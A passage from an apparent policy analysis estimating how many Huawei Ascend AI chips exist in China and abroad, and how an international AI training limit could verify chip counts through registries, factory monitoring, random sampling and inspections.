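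DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about 1 GW at Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, and notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. At the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's next building, 160,000 chips would use less than 300 MW, under a third of the site's power.

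### Small halls, unknown users and stored chips

Epoch AI generally includes a site if it expects the site's IT power to reach about 100 MW, although its threshold is lower outside the United States. A cluster of 910Cs reaches 100 MW at about 66,000 chips, and one with 40,000 chips needs only 60 MW. Its owner could also split the cluster among several buildings of 10 or 20 MW each. Halls of that size may be in existing city buildings, where their cooling units would not stand out.

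Large data centres can be inconspicuous too. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium accelerators. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as AI servers use more power. A government that wanted to hide a cluster might accept a less practical design, or spread the servers out to make cooling easier.

Images also do not show who uses the chips. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, but it could be training its own models on them, renting them to a dozen laboratories, or mainly running finished models. Arrangements between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret even in the United States, where far more documents are public.

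Chips in a warehouse produce no heat. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is making about 125,000 Ascends a month in 2026. If the usual delay between sale and use is four months, about 500,000 Ascends are in crates, in transit or in unfinished halls at any time, even if no one is trying to hide them. That is more than the estimated number at Horinger, Wuhu and Ulanqab combined.

### Ascends sold abroad

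Hardly any of the missing chips are likely to be outside China. In August 2026, Huawei offered to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascends. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), which draws on documents cited by Bloomberg, lists 1,408 Ascend 950DTs for training and 600 chips, a mix of 950DTs and 910Bs, for running models. Together, the chips would amount to at most about 1,000 H100e, or some 400 Nvidia B300s.

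The US response was out of proportion to the computing power involved, probably because Washington was more concerned about the precedent. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the State Department was assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Pixel Magazine reports that the Huawei deal would be the first confirmed export of Ascends for AI data centres, after more than a year of failed attempts to win customers in the Gulf and South-East Asia. If so, no installation in Korea had been confirmed by then either, and none appears to have become public since.

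Malaysia could become a larger customer. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that the government was seriously considering Huawei's hardware for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* names the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia as the project's manager. The chip under consideration was the 910C. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reported that the number of chips was unclear and that no one had announced a supplier.

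The Malaysian budget limits the number of chips. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Horinger comes to about $57,000 per installed chip, including the buildings. At that price, the whole budget would pay for about 8,700 chips. Those chips and the Egyptian offer together equal 0.7 per cent of the Ascends Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

General Prohibition 10 also gives foreign buyers a legal reason to hesitate. Сизов (2026) reports in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that the Malaysian government regards the choice as purely commercial, although US officials had warned against buying Huawei's chips.

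Supply may be the bigger obstacle. On 21 September, two weeks after the news from Malaysia, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei was putting its international plans on hold. No contract with either country appears to have become public by early December. In June, the head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America had said that the company was considering deploying Ascends there too (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

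If any of these plans went ahead, several organisations outside the United States would have a record of the chips.

| Place | Status in late 2026 | Ascends | Who would hold a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Huawei has made an offer | 2,008 | Huawei, the Egyptian government, Chinese and Egyptian customs |
| Malaysia | Under evaluation in September | Not disclosed | Huawei, Telekom Malaysia, Chinese and Malaysian customs |
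| Latin America | Under consideration in June | Not disclosed | Huawei, Chinese customs and customs in the receiving country |
| Gulf states | Earlier attempts failed | None confirmed | Nobody, unless there was an unreported sale |

The US government would ordinarily have no licence or shipment filing for any of them, though in Egypt's case the State Department knew enough about the offer to organise a competing one. Customs data are the most accessible alternative. In October 2026, Epoch AI used them to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone since 2022, and found that 72 per cent of the computing power went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

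Customs data show large flows of goods better than they identify Ascend chips. Declarations generally classify goods by broad type, so a few hundred Huawei AI servers arriving in Egypt could look much like any other servers from China. The buyer's contract would list the model and quantity. But if Huawei kept the chips and rented out their computing power through its own cloud business, as it might in Latin America, there would be no buyer or sales contract.

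## Obtaining counts that only China can supply

ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for the computing power of Chinese-designed chips is 540,000 H100e wide, mostly because it is unclear how to convert Ascends into H100e. That is more than six times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates is running at Horinger. An error that large matters a great deal when enforcing a limit on AI training, though it hardly affects a comparison of China's chip industry with Nvidia.

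### What an error of 540,000 H100e could hide

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips sustain in practice. At 35 per cent utilisation, 540,000 H100e running at the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second would perform about 10^27 operations in two months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, about 250 times fewer. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

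In a near-worst case, inspectors would rely on ChinaTalk's median of 904,000 H100e when the truth was at the top of the range, 1.1 million. They would miss 196,000 H100e, enough for 3.5 × 10^26 operations in two months. Some of that gap would come from known chips being faster than expected, not from hidden chips. But the total for Chinese designs has roughly doubled since ChinaTalk made its estimate, and the error has probably grown with it.

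The calculation also assumes that all the chips work on one run and exchange results quickly. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, 540,000 H100e in one place would need about 1.1 GW, nearly as much as Colossus 2, and nobody could hide that. Fifty sites with 11,000 H100e each would be easier to hide, but the links between them would be much slower. If that cut utilisation to 10 per cent, the run would reach 2.8 × 10^26 operations.

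Whether a hidden stock of chips is large enough to matter depends on the limit an agreement sets on training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed size. MIRI's limit is the lowest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would set the limit at ten times MIRI's, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would set it at a thousand times MIRI's.

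| Largest permitted run, in operations | Proposal | H100e needed to reach it in two months | The same in Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI draft treaty | 560 | 700 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 5,600 | 7,000 |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 557,000 | 705,000 |

Today's estimates might almost be precise enough for the highest limit, because a violator would need more chips than the difference between the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's range. But 700 Ascends would be enough to break the lowest limit, and no outside estimate is anywhere near that precise.

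MIRI's draft requires monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take more than five years to perform 10^24 operations at 35 per cent utilisation. A group of eleven Ascend 910Cs would exceed the memory threshold.

A limit that low cannot be enforced with satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the images reliably show data centres above 10 MW (about 10,000 H100s, by their estimate) if nobody is trying to hide the sites. They base this on a single classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and none of the smaller ones. Ascends use more electricity than H100s for the same work, so a 10 MW site would hold only enough Ascends to match about 4,800 H100s. Even those could exceed MIRI's limit more than eight times over in two months.

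### Counting chips as China makes them

A better count would have to start with China's own declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes that owners of large numbers of AI chips declare what they own and what they use it for. Verifiers would then check that the declarations are accurate and complete. A chip count mainly helps to check completeness, and China could supply figures for it at several points along the production chain.

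The first is the start of a wafer. If SMIC declared how many wafers it starts for each AI chip, estimators would no longer have to guess its capacity or the share that goes to accelerators, but they would still have to trust the yields it reported. Suppose SMIC starts 60,000 Ascend 950 wafers a year and declares a yield of 30 per cent when the real figure is 35. That would hide about 430,000 good dies a year, enough for some 170,000 finished chips, or 87,000 H100e. This is slightly more computing power than Epoch AI estimates is running at Horinger.

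SMIC has a commercial reason to keep its yields secret, since customers could use them to bargain over prices. Beijing also has a strategic reason to hide them, because Washington could use accurate yields to judge how well its controls on chipmaking equipment are working.

Foundries test dies before packaging, so monitors inside the factory could record how many pass, and there would be no need to trust the declared yield. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) describe a combination of inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. They consider it highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than a year. An audit would also find unfinished wafers.

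Monitors would miss any factory that China had not declared. Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret. That is probably true of a whole chain, but a single plant may be easier to hide, since it is already unclear who owns some factories linked to Huawei. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest also tracing critical tools and components, so that monitors could ask about any machine that never arrived at a declared factory. This would work best for imported machines, so it would become less effective as Chinese companies make more of their own.

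Factory monitoring is also the most intrusive of these measures. Inspectors would see how SMIC prints its finest patterns without EUV machines, and they might see chips made for the Chinese armed forces. American inspectors might recognise equipment brought to the factory in breach of US controls.

If China allowed a count at only one stage, packaging would be the best choice. Every Ascend passes through it, whether its dies came from SMIC or from the old TSMC stock, and whether it uses Korean HBM, Chinese HBM or another type of memory.

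The main loophole at this stage is that working chips could be declared as failed packages. If 80 per cent of packages work, the 1.5 million good chips of 2026 imply 375,000 rejects. If a tenth of the declared rejects worked, 37,500 chips would go uncounted, so inspectors would have to test rejects or watch workers destroy them. A packaging line is also probably easier to hide than a foundry, and outsiders are not yet certain which companies package Ascends.

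Counting HBM stacks at memory plants would provide a second check on the number of chips with HBM. The counts would not cover smuggled stacks or the Ascend 950PR, which probably contains no HBM. They would also reveal CXMT's yields, which investors and competitors would like to know.

Packaging records would reveal Huawei's suppliers and delivery dates. If inspectors found recently made Samsung memory, it would be evidence of smuggling, so Huawei has a reason to package the chips that use it somewhere else.

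### Following chips to data centres

A total for new chips does not show where they go. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) for the idea of tracking every chip from the factory to a data centre. A registry for this would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would report every transfer. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global version in which chipmakers also record production volumes, specifications and sales.

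Inspectors can check a registry by looking at a random sample of chips rather than every chip. If an owner has secretly moved a fraction f of the registered chips, a random sample of n will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. Suppose 40,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei had sold by March 2026 were at a secret site. If inspectors asked to see about 110 randomly chosen chips, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the owner could not produce at least one of them.

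Inspectors who sample from a list of serial numbers will miss chips that nobody registered. Owners could also copy a serial number onto a weaker chip. Security features inside the chip could make copying harder, but Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with such features. The US government would have little reason to trust a feature designed by Huawei, and neither would the Chinese government if Nvidia had designed it.

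The registry would also identify the military units, security agencies and companies that own AI chips. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns the chips less sensitive than information about how they are used, because a list of clusters does not contain a laboratory's models or methods. They accept that an adversary could use the list to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

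China might find it easier to declare data centres than individual chips. Operators would state each site's address, power supply, and the number and type of its accelerators, and outsiders could compare these with satellite images. If an operator declared 10,000 Ascend 910Cs at a site with enough cooling for 30 MW, the chips would account for only about half of that capacity, and inspectors would want to know what the rest was for. The declarations would not cover chips in warehouses or in small halls the owner left out. They would also show an adversary which power lines and substations China's AI services depend on.

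Inspectors could settle many of these doubts by opening the racks, if they knew which building to visit and arrived before anyone moved the chips. MIRI's draft lets one country demand a visit to a place it suspects, through challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But under Article III, these inspections need approval from a council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and both must agree to any new action. Read on its own, Article III would let either country block an inspection of its own territory.

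An inspector can count chips without seeing what they are computing. Companies would still have to admit foreigners to buildings that contain their models and their customers' data, and some of the buildings would be military. Baker and colleagues discuss ways for inspectors to confirm facts about a computation without seeing the models or data, but much of that technology does not yet exist. Counting chips relies on older methods such as cameras, ledgers and site visits, so China and the United States could start counting sooner.

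### Chips made before monitoring begins

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But any chip they miss stays outside the agreement for as long as it works. Besides the 1.5 million Ascends sold by March 2026, Huawei may still have several hundred thousand TSMC dies and a stock of foreign memory.

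MIRI's draft allows 120 days for an inventory of existing chips, which governments would check against past sales, inspections and power data. China could present its part of the inventory as a balance:

dies made in China + dies from abroad = dies in finished chips + dies in failed packages + discarded dies + dies in storage

It could draw up a similar one for memory. Anyone who falsified one entry would have to change another to keep the balance, and different organisations hold the evidence for each entry.

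| Entry | What inspectors could check | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from Chinese factories | Logs of wafers and die tests | SMIC and any other foundries |
| Dies from TSMC | Deliveries to Sophgo and other intermediaries | TSMC, and probably US officials |
| Foreign memory | Invoices and shipping records | Samsung, distributors, customs services |
| Finished chips | Packaging logs, serial numbers, purchases | Packaging companies, Huawei and its customers |
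| Chips in use | Electricity meters | Data centre operators and grid companies |
| Parts and chips in storage | Stock counts | Huawei and its warehouses |

SMIC's logs would be the most detailed evidence and the easiest for Beijing to alter. Falsifying several years of logs would still take a lot of work, because the wafer counts have to agree with purchases of blank wafers and chemicals and maintenance records for the machines.

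TSMC's records are more useful as a check because China does not control them. If Huawei declared only 2 million TSMC dies, the lowest of the published estimates, TSMC's records would show whether Huawei had left out another 900,000. Taiwan's status would complicate any agreement with Beijing on access to those records. MIRI's draft suggests copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

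Customers' accounts are another independent source. Baidu and the big telecom companies have audited books, so an inspector could compare their purchases of Ascends with the sales Huawei declares. The comparison would not cover chips that Huawei kept for its own cloud business, because those were never sold.

Failed packages are harder to check for past years, because Huawei has presumably thrown many of them away. If Huawei declared that 80 per cent of packages had worked when the true figure was 85, about 94,000 finished chips would be missing from the declaration. At the average speed of the Ascends sold by March 2026, those chips would equal about 57,000 H100e, a hundred times what a violator would need to reach MIRI's limit in two months.

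Serial numbers could help to expose a shortfall of this kind. If a manufacturer numbers its products in sequence and inspectors read k of them at random, the largest number they find, m, gives an estimate of the total:

total ≈ m + m/k − 1

Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way during the Second World War. If the highest serial number among 50 randomly chosen 910Cs were 900,000, the estimate would be about 918,000, with a typical error of around 18,000. The method fails if Huawei leaves gaps in its numbering, so inspectors would also need the factory to explain how it assigns the numbers.

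Electricity records can test claims about chips in use, though not about those in storage. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 40,000 Ascend 910Cs running all year would consume about 530 gigawatt-hours, and past meter readings would show whether a site had used that much. But Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a large, steady load does not prove that a building contains AI chips, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw one.

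People who worked at the factories might know what the documents leave out. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews are the measures governments could introduce with the least preparation. How well these work depends on how many people took part in the deception and how loyal those people are. A few warehouse workers could keep a stock of dies secret more easily than the staff of a data centre could hide a training run.

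Even with all these checks, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think the upper end would be difficult. The old stock will shrink as chips fail, but chips in storage should last longer than those in use. As developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, the limit will have to fall, and smaller hidden stocks will start to matter.

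### Whether a halt needs Chinese figures

The case for managing without China's own counts is that China makes so few chips. The difference between the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's range is only about 1.3 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Outside estimates are good enough to support that kind of judgement.

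They are not good enough for a halt, because a training limit is an absolute number and does not rise with Nvidia's sales. China's small share of world output would protect an agreement only if the limit were near 10^27 operations, and only until Chinese production grew substantially.

The opposite view is that no halt is safe without inspection. MIRI's draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips because the parties would not trust one another. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, an agreement covers only the computing power that its members choose to show. Baker and colleagues add that a violator will pick the easiest part of the system to evade, so a perfect registry would achieve little without a way to look for unregistered chips.

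This view is right about low limits, but inspection cannot provide certainty either. Governments would have to decide how large a hidden stock of chips they could tolerate and set the limit accordingly. A ban on runs of 10^24 operations would make little sense if the best available checks could miss 10,000 H100e, which could perform 18 times that many operations in two months.

Others argue, with good reason, that US export controls discourage China from disclosing the information an agreement would need. A registry of serial numbers, factories and owners would give BIS the list of individual Ascend chips that its guidance lacks, and officials could then act against the companies holding them. Factory logs would show which American tools SMIC still depends on, and so which parts and services the United States could cut off next.

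Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for coordination with authoritarian governments that takes "seriously the challenges of verifying compliance" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also wants the United States to hold "the line on export controls" while it negotiates.

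Export controls make a count easier in one respect, because they limit the number of Chinese chips. The United States could keep the controls and still make disclosure less risky for China, for example by promising not to use declared records in export-control cases, or by licensing the Ascends that China declares. Baker and colleagues suggest a larger incentive. If the United States could verify how China used exported chips, it might not need to ban whole categories of them.

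### What Beijing and Washington have said

Beijing linked cooperation with controls. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

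The two governments have been willing to talk about other risks. Their dialogue on AI came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome when Washington had made no matching statement. It also warns that worries about access and verification leave the talks vulnerable.

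In September, after a second summit, both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the dialogue in almost identical words, as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Chinese statement was a single page with little detail.

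Before the third summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump had said he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). New US restrictions on renting computing power to Chinese companies also took effect on 19 November.

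Neither government appears to have publicly proposed that the two countries count or inspect each other's chips. In a reciprocal arrangement, the United States would have to open its data centres and sales records to China, and it has far more to declare than China does.

Researchers have gone further than the officials. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how the two countries could turn AI commitments into claims that each could check. It says that arrangements acceptable to both would need more research, testing and discussion with the authorities. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use the existing dialogue to prepare verification measures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the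 G20 summit in Miami, where their main unfinished business is tariffs.
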